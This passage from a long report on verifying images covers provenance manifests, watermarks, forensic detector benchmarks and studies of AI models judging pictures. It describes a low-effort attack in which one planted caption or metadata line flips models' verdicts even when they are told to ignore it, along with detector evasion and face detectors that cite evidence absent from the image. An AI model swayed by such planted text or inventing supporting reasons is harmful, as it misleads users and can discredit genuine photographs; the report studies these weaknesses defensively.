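They submitted three versions of an image to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site, to see what the public would be told. The site found no credential on the version without a manifest. It identified the version with the honest manifest as AI-generated, but displayed the version with the misleading manifest as human-edited, with no mention of AI. The site doesn't look for watermarks, so it couldn't detect the contradiction.

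Nemecek and colleagues' remedy is a program that checks whether the manifest is valid, whether it discloses the use of AI and whether the watermark is present, and then compares the results. They ran it on seven groups of 500 images: unmarked, marked but unsigned, honestly signed, misleadingly signed, and three more misleadingly signed groups that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The program classified all 3,500 images correctly.

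The perfect score mainly reflects how well Pixel Seal survived. Even the worst image in the cropped group kept 90.2% of its watermark bits (about 231 of 256), when 192 would have been enough. The researchers did not try to remove the watermark. If a removal attack had succeeded, only the misleading manifest would have been left, and the joint check would have had nothing to compare it with. Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that this outcome is arguably more dangerous than the contradiction they studied.

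The test also included no real photographs. The decoder raised no false alarms on the 500 unmarked images, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The researchers signed everything with a certificate they had made themselves. The checking site warned that it didn't recognise the issuer, so a model that treats an unrecognised signer as unproven would have had reason to doubt the misleading record. A certificate from a recognised product would remove that warning, but the researchers did not test one.

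They also argue that C2PA's rules permit the omission, but that is doubtful for the manifest they describe, which has only an "edited" step. C2PA requires every standard manifest to record whether a program created the file or opened an existing one. That step must come first, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's guidance for developers, *Writing assertions and actions*. A strict validator could justifiably have rejected this manifest.

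Enforcing this rule would not close the gap, however, because an editing program that opens a picture of unknown provenance can issue a manifest that doesn't mention AI without anybody lying. Nemecek and colleagues suggest requiring signing programs to look for existing watermarks before they issue a manifest, which would catch many of these cases.

### How a model should read each state

Nemecek and colleagues sort files into five states. Their names for two of them are too confident for a model to repeat:

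| Manifest | AI watermark | Their name | What a model should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or invalid | Not found | Silent zone | Very little, so check the claim elsewhere |
| None, or invalid | Found | Fragile provenance | An AI tool probably made or edited at least part of the picture |
| Valid | Not found | Authenticated content | The record is as reliable as its signer, and someone may have removed a mark before signing |
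| Valid, discloses AI | Found | Verified synthetic | AI was involved, and the record may show how much |
| Valid, no mention of AI | Found | Authenticated fake | AI was probably involved and the record omits it, so look for the original |

The experiment did not include the third state. "Authenticated content" is a poor name for it, since a valid manifest can record that AI generated the picture. Some AI tools also sign their output without adding a watermark the decoder can read.

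The term "authenticated fake" is also misleading outside the laboratory. The test images were all synthetic, but a real photograph could have the same contradiction if, for example, a photographer removed a litter bin with an AI eraser and then exported the picture from a program that doesn't read watermarks.

Suppose 100,000 pictures have a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. Of these, 1,000 are AI-generated, and 600 of those still have a readable mark. The other 99,000 are photographs, and 1% of them (990) have a mark from an AI touch-up. The decoder also wrongly flags 0.1% of the remaining photographs (98). In total, the decoder's result contradicts the manifest for 1,688 pictures. AI was involved in about 94% of these, but only 36% are wholly synthetic, so a model that called them fake would usually be wrong.

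Jia and colleagues treat conflict as a separate state from missing evidence. They would record a disagreement between a manifest and a watermark that point to different AI services, rather than accept whichever signal has the higher score. This suits a model, which can report both findings and ask for an earlier copy. In a video, the two signals may not conflict, because they can apply to different parts. Real footage with a synthetic soundtrack could correctly have a camera's record for the pictures and an AI watermark in the audio.

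The Gemini app already receives both signals, but Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* gives no rule for what Gemini should conclude when they conflict. The app also can't read manifests stored separately from the file, which limits its use of Microsoft's second route.

### Whether to hide the weaker signals

Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results. Weaker signals would go to forensic investigators, who can treat them as one part of a longer inquiry. They worry that ordinary users will trust a weak result too much, and that attackers will plant signals for a tool to display. The first reversal scenario supports their recommendation, because a label that says only "AI detected" can discredit a real photograph even if the label is true.

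They do make exceptions. Journalists and civil society groups may need to see every signal. If people become suspicious of media without credentials, public tools may also have to show when provenance can't be established, for example on footage of an atrocity filmed by a witness whose phone couldn't sign it.

A strict version of the rule would hide valuable evidence. The watermark on the fake picture of Mitch McConnell was readable in screenshots, where no hash could match, so Microsoft's scheme would rate it low at best. Yet it was good evidence on the question people were asking. Microsoft's high standard is meant for a different question, whether a file is an exact copy of the one somebody signed.

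A model can use such evidence without treating it as proof. In the earlier example, a watermark detection had a likelihood ratio of 36 in favour of "fake". A model that had put the probability of a fake at 10% should raise it to 80% after that detection. If the tool did not report the result, the model would stay at 10%. But if the model reported that 80% as "this image is fake", it would be wrong one time in five, and the user could not tell which times those were.

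Google makes this mistake in its own documentation. Its help page says that if Gemini doesn't detect SynthID, the image "wasn't created or edited by Google AI", but it also says that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations and that some edits are too small to leave one. A model that repeated the first statement would overstate what the test can show.

The European Code takes a middle position. The Commission's text requires a detection result to show, as far as technically feasible, whether it comes from metadata, a watermark, forensic detection or another technique. It encourages companies to offer the full detail in tiers, so that the public isn't overwhelmed, and lets them restrict forensic results to verified experts because the methods are not yet mature. According to Creatives Unite's *Roadmap to August*, the second draft called for detectors to provide confidence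 scores. The final measure on displaying results doesn't mention them.

A detection result that names the technique is more useful to a model than a single overall grade, because the model can then apply that technique's error rate and avoid counting related signals twice. The Code also requires companies to provide, on request, a signed copy of a detection result with a hash of the file and a time-stamp. A user could give a model this copy instead of a screenshot of a green tick, and the model's software could verify it.

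Young and colleagues advise against disclosing an AI detector's confidence scores even to trusted partners, because attackers can use the scores to learn how to fool it. A chatbot that reported the scores to anyone who asked would let attackers easily bypass that restriction. Replacing exact scores with broad bands, such as "weak" and "strong" with a published error rate for each, would still give the model most of the information it needs while revealing less to attackers.

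On balance, a model should receive the weaker signals, provided each comes with its source and a measured reliability. Without them, the model can't distinguish between a broken manifest, a stripped one and a watermark without a record. What the model tells the user should depend on the stakes. Jia and colleagues argue that a sensitive signal may be enough to prioritise a closer look, while a public accusation needs the strongest corroboration. If the hospital photograph had a watermark but no surviving manifest, the model could reasonably tell the user that an AI tool had probably made or edited part of the picture, and ask where the earliest copy came from. That evidence would not justify saying that the photographer had invented the strike.

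## Benchmarks of forensic detectors

If the hospital photograph had no manifest or watermark, a model could judge it only by its pixels. Forensic detectors are made for this case, but the traces they detect can change with each new image generator.

### What detectors read

Some traces come from the camera, such as the fixed pattern of sensor noise that can tie a photograph to one device. Others come from processing. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and rounds off the detail in each, so a pasted region with a different compression history may not match its surroundings. Many image generators work out a picture on a small grid and then enlarge it, a step called upsampling. Because upsampling calculates new pixels from their neighbours by the same rule everywhere, it leaves a faint repeating pattern that a detector can find by breaking the picture down into frequencies.

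Upsampling patterns differ between generators, so a detector may learn to recognise one generator's patterns instead of synthetic images in general. Jia and colleagues describe how researchers then turned to reconstruction, in which the detector runs a picture through a generator's own encoding and decoding steps and measures how much it changes. A generated picture may change differently from a photograph, but the result also depends on which generator made the picture and what happened to it afterwards.

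Many newer detectors start from a large vision model trained on millions or billions of pictures. That model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called features, and researchers train a much smaller program to tell real pictures from synthetic ones using those features. Video detectors either combine results from single frames or look for movement that changes implausibly between frames.

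### Camera identification

Sensor noise has the longest record of error analysis. Researchers introduced the first computational method in 2005, and the large Flickr study, which covered some 6,900 cameras, later set the standard version for use in court. It treats a photograph as a sum:

picture = scene + (scene × sensor pattern) + other noise

The pattern scales with the scene's brightness, so it is faintest where the picture is dark. The examiner scores how far the best match stands out from the background, and a score above 60 counts as a match. In the Flickr study, this rule recognised 97.62% of true matches and wrongly matched 0.0024% of the other pictures.

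Martin and colleagues tested the same rule on 8,400 photographs from 28 phones, a third of them deliberately too dark and a third too bright. It matched every normally exposed photograph to the right phone, but only 85.7% of the dark ones and 82.9% of the bright ones.

Those averages are misleading because the method recognised only 0.14% of the dark photographs from the four Google Pixel 2 phones, but all of those from the other 24 phones. Martin and colleagues suspect that Google's undisclosed image processing caused the misses.

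False matches are more worrying in court. For the OnePlus 5, they rose from 0.16% of normal pictures to 3.3% of dark ones, which cuts the likelihood ratio of a match from about 625 to about 31. The results were worse when the method learned the phone's pattern from dark pictures too. Across all the phones, it then recognised almost every true match but wrongly matched 15.7% of the other pictures, for a ratio of about 6. A photograph of a hospital hit at night could easily be this dark, so an examiner should use error rates for that phone and exposure.

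A failed camera match is poor evidence that a picture is synthetic. An AI-generated image should match no camera, but a genuine photograph won't match either if the examiner compares it with the wrong phone.

### New generators

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

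In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) measured how far AUROC falls on recent video. They collected 271 real clips of one person speaking and had Google's Gemini write a description of each. Seven recent video generators produced 2,420 fakes from the descriptions and, in some cases, the first frame. The real and fake clips therefore showed similar people, rooms and lighting, which made it harder for a detector to tell them apart by subject matter.

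Two detectors that examine movement between frames scored much lower on DF26 than on CelebDF++, an older benchmark of face swaps and talking faces. DFD-FCG fell from 94.3% to 49.8%, and PwTF-DVD fell from 92.3% to 63.1%. The best of the nine detectors tested reached only 69.7% on DF26.

Some results were far worse than guessing. On clips from Grok Imagine, the detector DFD-FCG scored 20.5%, so it usually rated the real clip as more suspicious than the fake. Reversing its verdicts would help on those clips but hurt on text-prompted clips from another generator, HunyuanVideo, where it scored 76.5%.

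The comparison puts the detectors at some disadvantage, because all nine were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, while DF26 contains only fully generated scenes. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on a small set of HunyuanVideo clips, its AUROC rose from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok Imagine and from 76.6% to 95.6% on Google's Veo 3.1. It stayed at about 70% on Kling, and retraining on clips from a different generator, LTX, lowered the average AUROC across all generators. New training data can evidently restore much of a detector's performance, but it's hard to know in advance which data will work.

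People did little better. Volunteers caught 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and wrongly called 24.0% of the real clips fake. They caught only 25.2% of the clips that LTX made from a real first frame, about the rate expected if those clips looked exactly like real video. Several detectors ranked the same clips fairly well, with AUROCs of around 80%, so the detectors were using traces that people couldn't see.

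*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports that open-source detectors had already lost 45% to 50% of their AUROC on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated in 2024. That collection is now more useful for studying the history of detection than for learning about today's generators.

A better record of the decline over time comes from Community Notes, the system on X through which users attach corrections to misleading posts. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that they classified as AI-generated on the basis of these notes. They added an equal number of real photographs with misleading captions, matched by year, and tested three specialised detectors and three multimodal models. The table gives the share of synthetic images that four of the six systems caught:

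| System | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (detector) | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| BFree (detector) | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B (multimodal model) | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (multimodal model) | 61.1% | 45.7% |

The share of real photographs that each system wrongly flagged stayed roughly stable. A company that monitored only complaints about false accusations would therefore not have noticed that its detector was missing more and more fakes.

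A keyword search and a multimodal model assigned the labels in this study, and a manual check agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels and 92% of the "miscaptioned" ones. Labeling errors make every system look somewhat worse than it is. Some notes also cite Grok's opinion as evidence, so Grok may occasionally have helped to create the label it was later tested against. Neither problem obviously explains such a steep fall.

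### Commercial products

Companies that sell detectors can retrain them often, and some of their products do much better. In July 2026, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues tested five products on 79 fakes and 21 real photographs in *VendorBench-100*. They chose difficult fakes, including face swaps, stills from AI video and real photographs with small AI edits. Of the 100 images, 78 were also tiny, at most 256 pixels on the longer side.

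| Product | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 98.7% | 3 of 21 | 97.9% |
| Reality Defender | 83.5% | 2 of 21 | 89.0% |
| TruthScan | 35.4% | 0 of 21 | 92.3% |
| Hive | 30.4% | 0 of 21 | 90.0% |
| Sightengine | 25.3% | 0 of 21 | 70.2% |

Neural Defend's result is impressive on such hard material. But three false alarms in 21 real pictures is a lot for a tool that might be used to accuse a photographer of fraud, and the test is too small to establish the real rate. The three products with no false alarms aren't necessarily reliable either, because a product that wrongly flagged 13% of real pictures would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 21.

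Accuracy would be a poor way to rank these products, because a program that always answered "fake" would be correct on 79% of the images. GLM-5.2, one of seven multimodal models in the same test, came close to doing that, labeling every real photograph as fake and still scoring 71%.

### When the score follows the file format

A detector can score well on a benchmark by recognizing file formats instead of signs that an image was generated. In many training collections, most real images are JPEG files because they came from cameras and websites, while most generated ones are PNG files saved straight from the generator. A detector that learns only to tell JPEG from PNG will do very well on a test with the same imbalance.

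In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (November 2026), Xu, Zhou and colleagues describe a test that separates the two. They took 150 real and 150 generated images from each of 24 public collections and used four versions of every image: the original, a JPEG, a WebP file and a simulation of three reposts on social platforms. They tested each version of the real images against each version of the generated ones, for 16 pairings in all.

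If a detector ignores format, it should score about the same when the real images are JPEGs and the generated ones are WebP files as it does the other way round. Xu and colleagues call the average difference between such swapped pairings the format gap. The table shows it for five of the ten trained detectors they tested:

| Detector | Format gap, in points of AUROC | AUROC in the worst pairing |
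|---|---|---|
| NPR | 35.7 | 13.2% |
| GAPL | 26.4 | 45.7% |
| OmniAID | 12.7 | 70.3% |
| Simple classifier on DINOv3 features | 3.0 | 88.6% |
| CuRe | 0.6 | 91.1% |

GAPL had averaged 98.4% on standard benchmarks, which did not reveal that it could do worse than guessing when the formats changed. CuRe's result shows that a trained detector can largely avoid the shortcut.

A news photograph's format mostly depends on which app last saved it. A detector with a large format gap could flag the hospital photograph because of the messaging app its owner used. The model's software could cause the same error if it converts or shrinks the picture before sending it to the detector.

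### What a flag is worth

The true and false positive rates in the Community Notes study convert directly into likelihood ratios. GPT-5-mini, the most accurate system in the study, flagged 55.0% of the synthetic images and 15.1% of the real ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 (0.550/0.151) in favour of "synthetic". The specialised detector SPAI flagged 41.5% of the synthetic images and 24.7% of the real ones, for a ratio of about 1.7.

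These are weak signals. If a model gave a picture a 50% chance of being synthetic, a flag from GPT-5-mini alone should raise that estimate to 79%, and a flag from SPAI alone should raise it to 63%. The absence of a flag should lower the estimate only to 35% for GPT-5-mini alone, or 44% for SPAI alone.

Even a much better detector will mostly raise false alarms where fakes are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 5% of real ones, and that 2% of the images it checks are synthetic. Out of 10,000 images:

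- 200 are synthetic, and the detector flags 180 of them.
- 9,800 are real, and the detector flags 490 of them.

Only 180 of the 670 flagged images are synthetic, or 27%. The general formula, which Jia and colleagues recommend for judging whether a detector is fit for use, is:

chance that a flagged image is synthetic = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the share of images that are synthetic, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. On a test set that is half synthetic, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure even though it is useless to a platform screening ordinary uploads.

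Reducing false alarms helps such a platform far more than catching more fakes. If the detector caught every synthetic image but still flagged 5% of real ones, the 27% would rise only to 29%. If it still caught 90% but flagged 1% of real images, the figure would rise to 65%.

People don't ask a model about random uploads, however. They ask about pictures that already seem suspicious, so the starting probability should usually be higher than 2%. Community Notes gives a rough idea of how much higher. Among the image posts that Chrysidis and colleagues analysed, all of which users had reported as misleading, 16.3% contained AI-generated images. From that starting point, a flag from the better detector would imply a 78% chance that the image is synthetic, and a flag from GPT-5-mini 42%. (This assumes that the false positive rates also hold for edited photographs, which the study didn't test.)

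In the same collection, 60.2% of the images were real photographs with misleading captions. A perfect forensic detector would classify them all as authentic and would not detect the misleading captions.

### Thresholds, calibration and abstention

TruthScan had the second-highest AUROC of the five commercial products but caught barely a third of the fakes. It usually scored fakes higher than real photographs, but most fakes still scored below the 50% needed for a flag. A lower threshold would catch more of them, though VendorBench-100 has too few real photographs to estimate reliably how many false alarms that would add.

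A detector is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that 80% of the images it scores at 80% are synthetic. AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so a detector can rank images well and still be badly calibrated. Miyachi and Uys evaluate a detector made by their employer, BitMind, but they report frankly that its calibration was reasonable on clean files and became much worse after heavy manipulation and recompression. Many files that reach a model are in this condition.

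A detector that is perfectly calibrated on a test set will be miscalibrated where fakes are more or less common than in that set. If half of the test set is synthetic, a score of 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. Where only 2% of pictures are synthetic, a picture with the same score has about a 16% chance of being synthetic.

One remedy is to let a detector abstain unless its score is extreme. BitMind's video detector has an AUROC of 82.2% on Deepfake-Eval-2024. At a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of real videos, it catches 24% of the fakes. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 24, which makes it much stronger evidence than anything in the Community Notes study. The lack of a flag has a ratio of 0.77, so it barely changes the odds that a video is fake. The useful outputs at this threshold are therefore "probably synthetic" and "no finding". Reporting unflagged videos as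 "real" would mislabel about three-quarters of the fakes.

A detector that is allowed to abstain can also look better than it is by answering only the easy cases. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore report the share of images each product answered alongside its accuracy on those images. A model needs both figures to choose between detectors.

### What a negative result is worth

*Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of an uninformative negative result. It tested NPR, the detector with the largest format gap, on images before and after people sent them through social apps. NPR classified 95.7% of the real originals and 25.1% of the AI-generated originals as real, so a negative result cut the odds that an image was synthetic to about a quarter of their previous value. After transmission, it classified 99.8% of both real and AI-generated images as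 real, so a negative result had a likelihood ratio of 1 and left the odds unchanged.

A new generator can have the same effect. The detector with rates of 90% and 5%, for example, might flag only 5% of a new generator's images, the same rate at which it flags real ones. If that generator produces half of the fakes in circulation, the detector will catch 47.5% of all fakes. A flag is still fairly good evidence, since its likelihood ratio falls only from 18 to 9.5. But a negative result, which would have lowered a 50% suspicion to 10%, now lowers it only to 36%. If there is reason to think that any fake would have come from the new generator, a negative result should not change the model's estimate.

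Developers can't test a detector on generators that don't exist yet, so published error rates are always somewhat out of date. Deliberate evasion can lower detection rates further, so a negative result is least reliable for material from people who have the most to gain from faking it.

### General-purpose vision features

The strongest reason for optimism is the performance of recent vision models that weren't designed for forensics. Zhou and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier on the features produced by several of these models, without changing the models themselves. All the generated images used for training came from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With features from Meta's DINOv3, the classifier averaged 94.0% accuracy on four collections of images from social media and online communities. The best specialised detector reached 85.0%, and most of the others did little better than guessing.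 The same kind of classifier reached only 63.6% with features from DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2.

These features also remained useful after images were sent through social apps. The DINOv3 classifier caught 71.2% of AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 2.0% of real ones, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 36. This is good evidence by the standards of this field, and NPR was useless on the same test.

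Xu and colleagues went further and used no generated images to decide what the detector should look for. Their method relies on vision models that represent pictures and text in the same space. The simplest version gives each picture this score:

score = picture · ("an AI-generated image" − "a real image")

The phrases stand for the lists of numbers that the model produces for them, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. A picture scores highly if it lies in the direction from the second phrase to the first. This gave an average AUROC of 95.7% across the 24 collections with Perception Encoder, a model from 2025, but 55.7% with OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021. The full method, SaySee, uses many more pairs of phrases and corrects for file format. It reached 98.2% with the best vision model, but needed 5,000 generated images to set its threshold.

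Newer vision models may outperform CLIP because they have probably seen many AI-generated pictures during training. Such pictures have flooded the web since 2023, often with captions that name the generator. To test this explanation, Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of DINOv3 with the same design. The version trained on web images caught 89.5% of the fakes in one difficult collection, while the version trained on satellite images caught 12.1%.

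That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic images, because the satellite version had also seen hardly any ordinary photographs. The same paper also tested Google's SigLIP 2, which relies on images collected in 2022, before most of the surge in synthetic images, and doesn't associate synthetic pictures with phrases such as "AI generated". Yet a classifier using its features averaged 82.2% on the social media and community collections. Exposure to synthetic images probably explains much of the advantage, but better features in general must explain some of it.

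If exposure does matter, the advantage will fade over time, because a vision model can't have seen pictures from generators that appeared after its training data was collected. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the DINOv3 classifier's AUROC fell from 97.6% on standard benchmarks to 87.2% on collections from the latest generators. SaySee's fell less, from 99.7% to 96.3%, but it scored only 87.5% on the hardest of those collections.

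The DINOv3 classifier also often misses AI edits to part of a photograph, detecting between 45% and 61% of them, depending on the editing tool. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the classifier works from a summary of the whole picture, in which the untouched parts obscure the traces of editing. This kind of detector could easily miss a single missile added to the sky in a real photograph of a hospital.

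Regular retraining can slow the ageing of detectors. BitMind runs an open competition that pays participants for better detectors and for fakes that current detectors miss, and it builds its products from the results. Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions on images and videos from generators that an older version had not been trained on. The AUROC rose from 84.2% to 90.2% for images and from 86.4% to 93.6% for video. These are a company's figures for its own product, but they are consistent with the DF26 retraining experiment, in which training on the right new examples recovered much of the lost performance.

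A detector's result should come with the date of the detector's training data and that of any vision model it relies on. A model that knows these dates can still take a flag from an old detector seriously if the detector's false positive rate has held steady. If the same detector does not flag a picture that may have come from a generator newer than its training data, the model should report that the test was inconclusive.

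## Experiments on AI models that judge images

A model that receives a detector's score, a watermark reading or a manifest still has to judge how reliable it is. Researchers have tested parts of that skill separately, beginning with how well models judge images without outside help.

### Pixels alone

*Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six commercial models on 400 portraits. Fifty were real photographs from Flickr, and the rest came from seven image generators that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in December 2025. In one test, each model classified single portraits as real or AI-generated. In the other, it was given a real and a generated portrait together and had to identify the generated one. Guessing would score about 50% in either test.

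| Model | Accuracy on single portraits | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.8% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 69.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.5% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 62.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 61.3% |
| Seed 1.6 | 56.8% | 55.7% |

OpenAI's models improved by about 20 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and today's models may well do better. But the generators are improving too. The six models' average accuracy on single portraits was 80.6% when the generator was Flux.2 Pro and only 50.4% when it was Gemini 3. Models were not significantly better at judging pictures from their own company's generator.

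Tests on portraits cover only one kind of image, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. The Community Notes study is a better guide for news pictures because it measured missed fakes and false alarms separately.

Salamon and colleagues also found that Gemini did not benefit from Google's own watermark, SynthID, when judging pictures. It was 10% less accurate on pictures with an intact watermark than on versions where the researchers had disrupted it. They suggest that watermarking may smooth away some of the flaws that models look for. The processing that disrupted the watermark could equally have added flaws. Either way, there is no sign that Gemini could read the watermark from the pixels.

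### Reasons that the picture doesn't support

Models usually explain their verdicts, and specific explanations are persuasive. A user who reads that the smoke above a hospital has an unnatural texture may treat this as evidence separate from the verdict.

Salamon and colleagues found these explanations honest. They showed each model ten portraits five times, and one researcher compared 48 of each model's explanations with the pictures and found no invented flaws. The test was lenient, however, because a reason could be counted as invented only when the model's verdict was correct, and a complaint such as "unnatural image texture" is hard to refute. Salamon and colleagues also warn that the one researcher who checked the explanations may have seen what they expected to see.

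*Not Every Cue Is Evidence* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found much worse results for ten specialised programs that detect manipulated faces and describe their evidence in words. Across four collections of faces, 36% to 72% of correct verdicts cited evidence the image didn't support. A program called EDD was right about 99% of the images in one collection, yet 38.5% of those correct verdicts cited unsupported evidence.

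Zhou and colleagues blame the training data. The people who build these datasets know how they made each fake, so they may label a face swap with "jawline blending artifact" even if the picture is too small or blurred to show one. A model trained on such labels learns to mention jawlines whenever it flags a possible face swap. When experienced annotators checked the labels against the pictures, they found support for only 21% to 51% of them, depending on the dataset.

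The remedy is to filter the labels before training. One of the filter's two checks hides the parts of the picture most relevant to a label and measures whether the label then becomes less likely. If hiding the jaw makes no difference to a label about the jaw, the label probably reflects habit rather than the picture. Training on filtered labels helped, but the program still cited unsupported evidence in 22% to 27% of its correct verdicts.

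These were specialised face detectors, so the percentages don't carry over to general chatbots. The results still show that a correct verdict is weak evidence that the explanation given for it is correct. A user should count the explanation as further evidence only if it names something the user can find in the picture.

### One line of text against the picture

Most pictures reach a model with text, such as a caption, a file record or a user's question. *Text Over Image* (Chiu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one line of text can change a model's verdict on the same picture.

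The researchers chose medical images because fakes could support fraudulent insurance claims and insurers see scans alongside records. The set began with 1,200 real images: 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin lesions from public collections, and 200 children's chest X-rays from a private one. Google's image editor then altered a copy of each to show a different diagnosis. A second Google model rejected implausible results, and clinicians reviewed the rest.

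Each of 17 models judged every image under five conditions: the image alone, the image with a basic record of patient details and diagnosis, and the image with that record plus each of three "Source" lines. The lines read "Hospital", "AI-preprocessed" and "Edited by Nano Banana (AI Editing Technique)". Nano Banana is Google's image editor. Each line appeared with both real and altered images. The models were GPT-5 and four other commercial models, five medical models, five general models that anyone can download, and two models built to detect fakes.

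The Nano Banana line cut accuracy on real images by an average of 61.1 points. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, correctly accepted 97.6% of the real adult chest X-rays with the basic record and none of them once the line was added. The accuracy of the commercial Gemini models also fell to nearly zero. Accuracy collapsed in the larger of two Qwen models but fell much less in the smaller one, so greater size did not prevent the drop.

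The same line raised accuracy on altered images by about 60 points. It pushed the models towards "fake" by almost the same amount whether or not the image was altered, so they had not become better at seeing the edits.

The vaguer "AI-preprocessed" line had a weaker effect in the same direction. The "Hospital" line made little difference to verdicts on real images, but it reversed between 46% and 75% of the verdicts on the few altered images that models had caught, depending on the collection. Even the basic record could lower a model's detection rate. InternVL-3.5 8B caught 32.4% of the altered skin images when it received only the images and 10.0% when it also received the patient's details.

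To find out how the text influenced the models, Chiu and colleagues asked each one to give a final answer and a separate judgment of the picture alone in the same reply. On real images, the general and commercial models more often changed only the final answer, still answering that the picture itself looked real, while the medical models more often changed both. Changing both is worse because the model then reports visual evidence that it would not have reported without the text.

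A model is sometimes right to follow the text. If a hospital's own software writes "edited with AI" in a record, the image probably was edited, and a doctor would be right to believe the record over a convincing picture. A model that is 97% sure an X-ray is real puts the odds at about 32 to 1. The line justifies lowering those odds to even only if it is at least 32 times as common on edited images as on real ones. That is plausible for an automatic entry in a well-run hospital, but not for a caption anyone could have typed. The experiment didn't vary who wrote the line or how reliable they were, so it can't show how much of the shift was excessive.

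The researchers retested MedGemma-27B on the images where the Nano Banana line had misled it, this time telling it directly to ignore the "Source" field. It answered correctly on only 17.2% of the adult chest X-rays, 28.3% of the children's and 1.8% of the skin images. Developers therefore can't rely on an instruction to stop a model from using text it has already read.

This weakness allows a reversal attack that takes very little effort, because unsigned metadata is easy to rewrite. If the model's software passes along the caption or Exif fields, a false note in either could be enough to discredit the hospital photograph. The attacker may not need to forge a watermark or fool a forensic detector.

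### Judging the picture before reading the text

Chiu and colleagues propose a remedy with four stages, which needs no retraining:

1. Another AI model reads the record without the image and flags any field that could settle the question by itself.
2. The software replaces the flagged values with "Unknown" and asks for a new verdict. If the verdict changes, the field was responsible.
3. The model judges the image with no text at all and states its confidence.
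4. The software chooses a verdict by a fixed rule. It normally uses the one based on the image alone. If the field had changed the verdict and the model's confidence in the image is not high, it uses the verdict from the second stage, made with the field blanked out.

For the MedGemma-27B cases, the remedy restored accuracy to between 99.2% and 100%. Showing the model only the image would have restored it to between 91.8% and 96.5%, so hiding the text accounted for most of the recovery. With a second model, Lingshu-7B, and the vaguer "AI-preprocessed" line, the full remedy did no better than showing only the image.

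This was an easy test for the remedy, because it covered only cases in which the text had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Almost all the MedGemma-27B cases appear to have been real images. They included 488 adult chest X-rays, exactly the number of real ones that the model had accepted before the line was added. A program that always answered "real" would also have scored close to 100%. The test doesn't show how many altered images the remedy would miss.

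Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy also discards true fields. Applied to a C2PA manifest, it would throw away a trustworthy signer's statement that AI made the picture, which is often the best evidence available. The order of the steps is still worth keeping. If the software records the model's verdict on the image alone before showing it the text, it can measure how much the text changed the verdict and compare that with how much influence the source of the text deserves.

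### Place and date in the news

Peterka and Bohacek (2025), in *Large Language Models and Provenance Metadata for Determining the Relevance of Images*, built a prototype that extracts the C2PA record of each picture in a news article and uses a small language model to judge whether the recorded place, date and edits fit the story. They couldn't evaluate the prototype because they knew of no collection of news articles whose pictures had such records.

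*Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata for Media Relevance Assessment* (Peterka and Bohacek, 2025) presents 637 combinations of news article and provenance record. Four paid annotators read 200 articles and estimated where and when each main picture was taken. GPT-4o then invented unrelated places and dates, and the researchers embedded the estimated and invented details in the images with C2PA software, so the provenance was simulated. Each record has a correct place, a correct date, both or neither.

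Six language models received the headline, the article, the caption and the recorded place and date, but not the picture. Each had to answer separately whether the place and the date were relevant to the story.

| Model | Correct on place | Correct on date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 77% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 73% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 69% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 42% |
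| Phi 3.5 Vision | 64% | 48% |

GPT-4o did fairly well on place, but was right about both place and date only 45% of the time. In one example, an article from June 2024 described an attack on a restaurant owner in Albany on 29 May. GPT-4o accepted Albany as a picture's location, but rejected May 2024 as its date because the article was mostly about the victim's recovery in June.

The scores for dates may understate the models' ability, because the annotators found dates difficult too. On five articles that all four annotators labelled, they gave the correct place 80% of the time and the correct date only 56% of the time. If an annotator recorded the wrong month and a model rightly called it irrelevant, the benchmark would count the model's answer as a mistake.

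The scores for places, on the other hand, may overstate the models' ability. The researchers told GPT-4o to invent places that were "absolutely unrelated" to the real one, so a model could often spot a false record by noticing the wrong country. People who reuse old footage usually choose something more plausible. The video of Ashdod that users passed off as Tel Aviv came from the right country and a related conflict, so only identifying the exact place or date would have exposed it.

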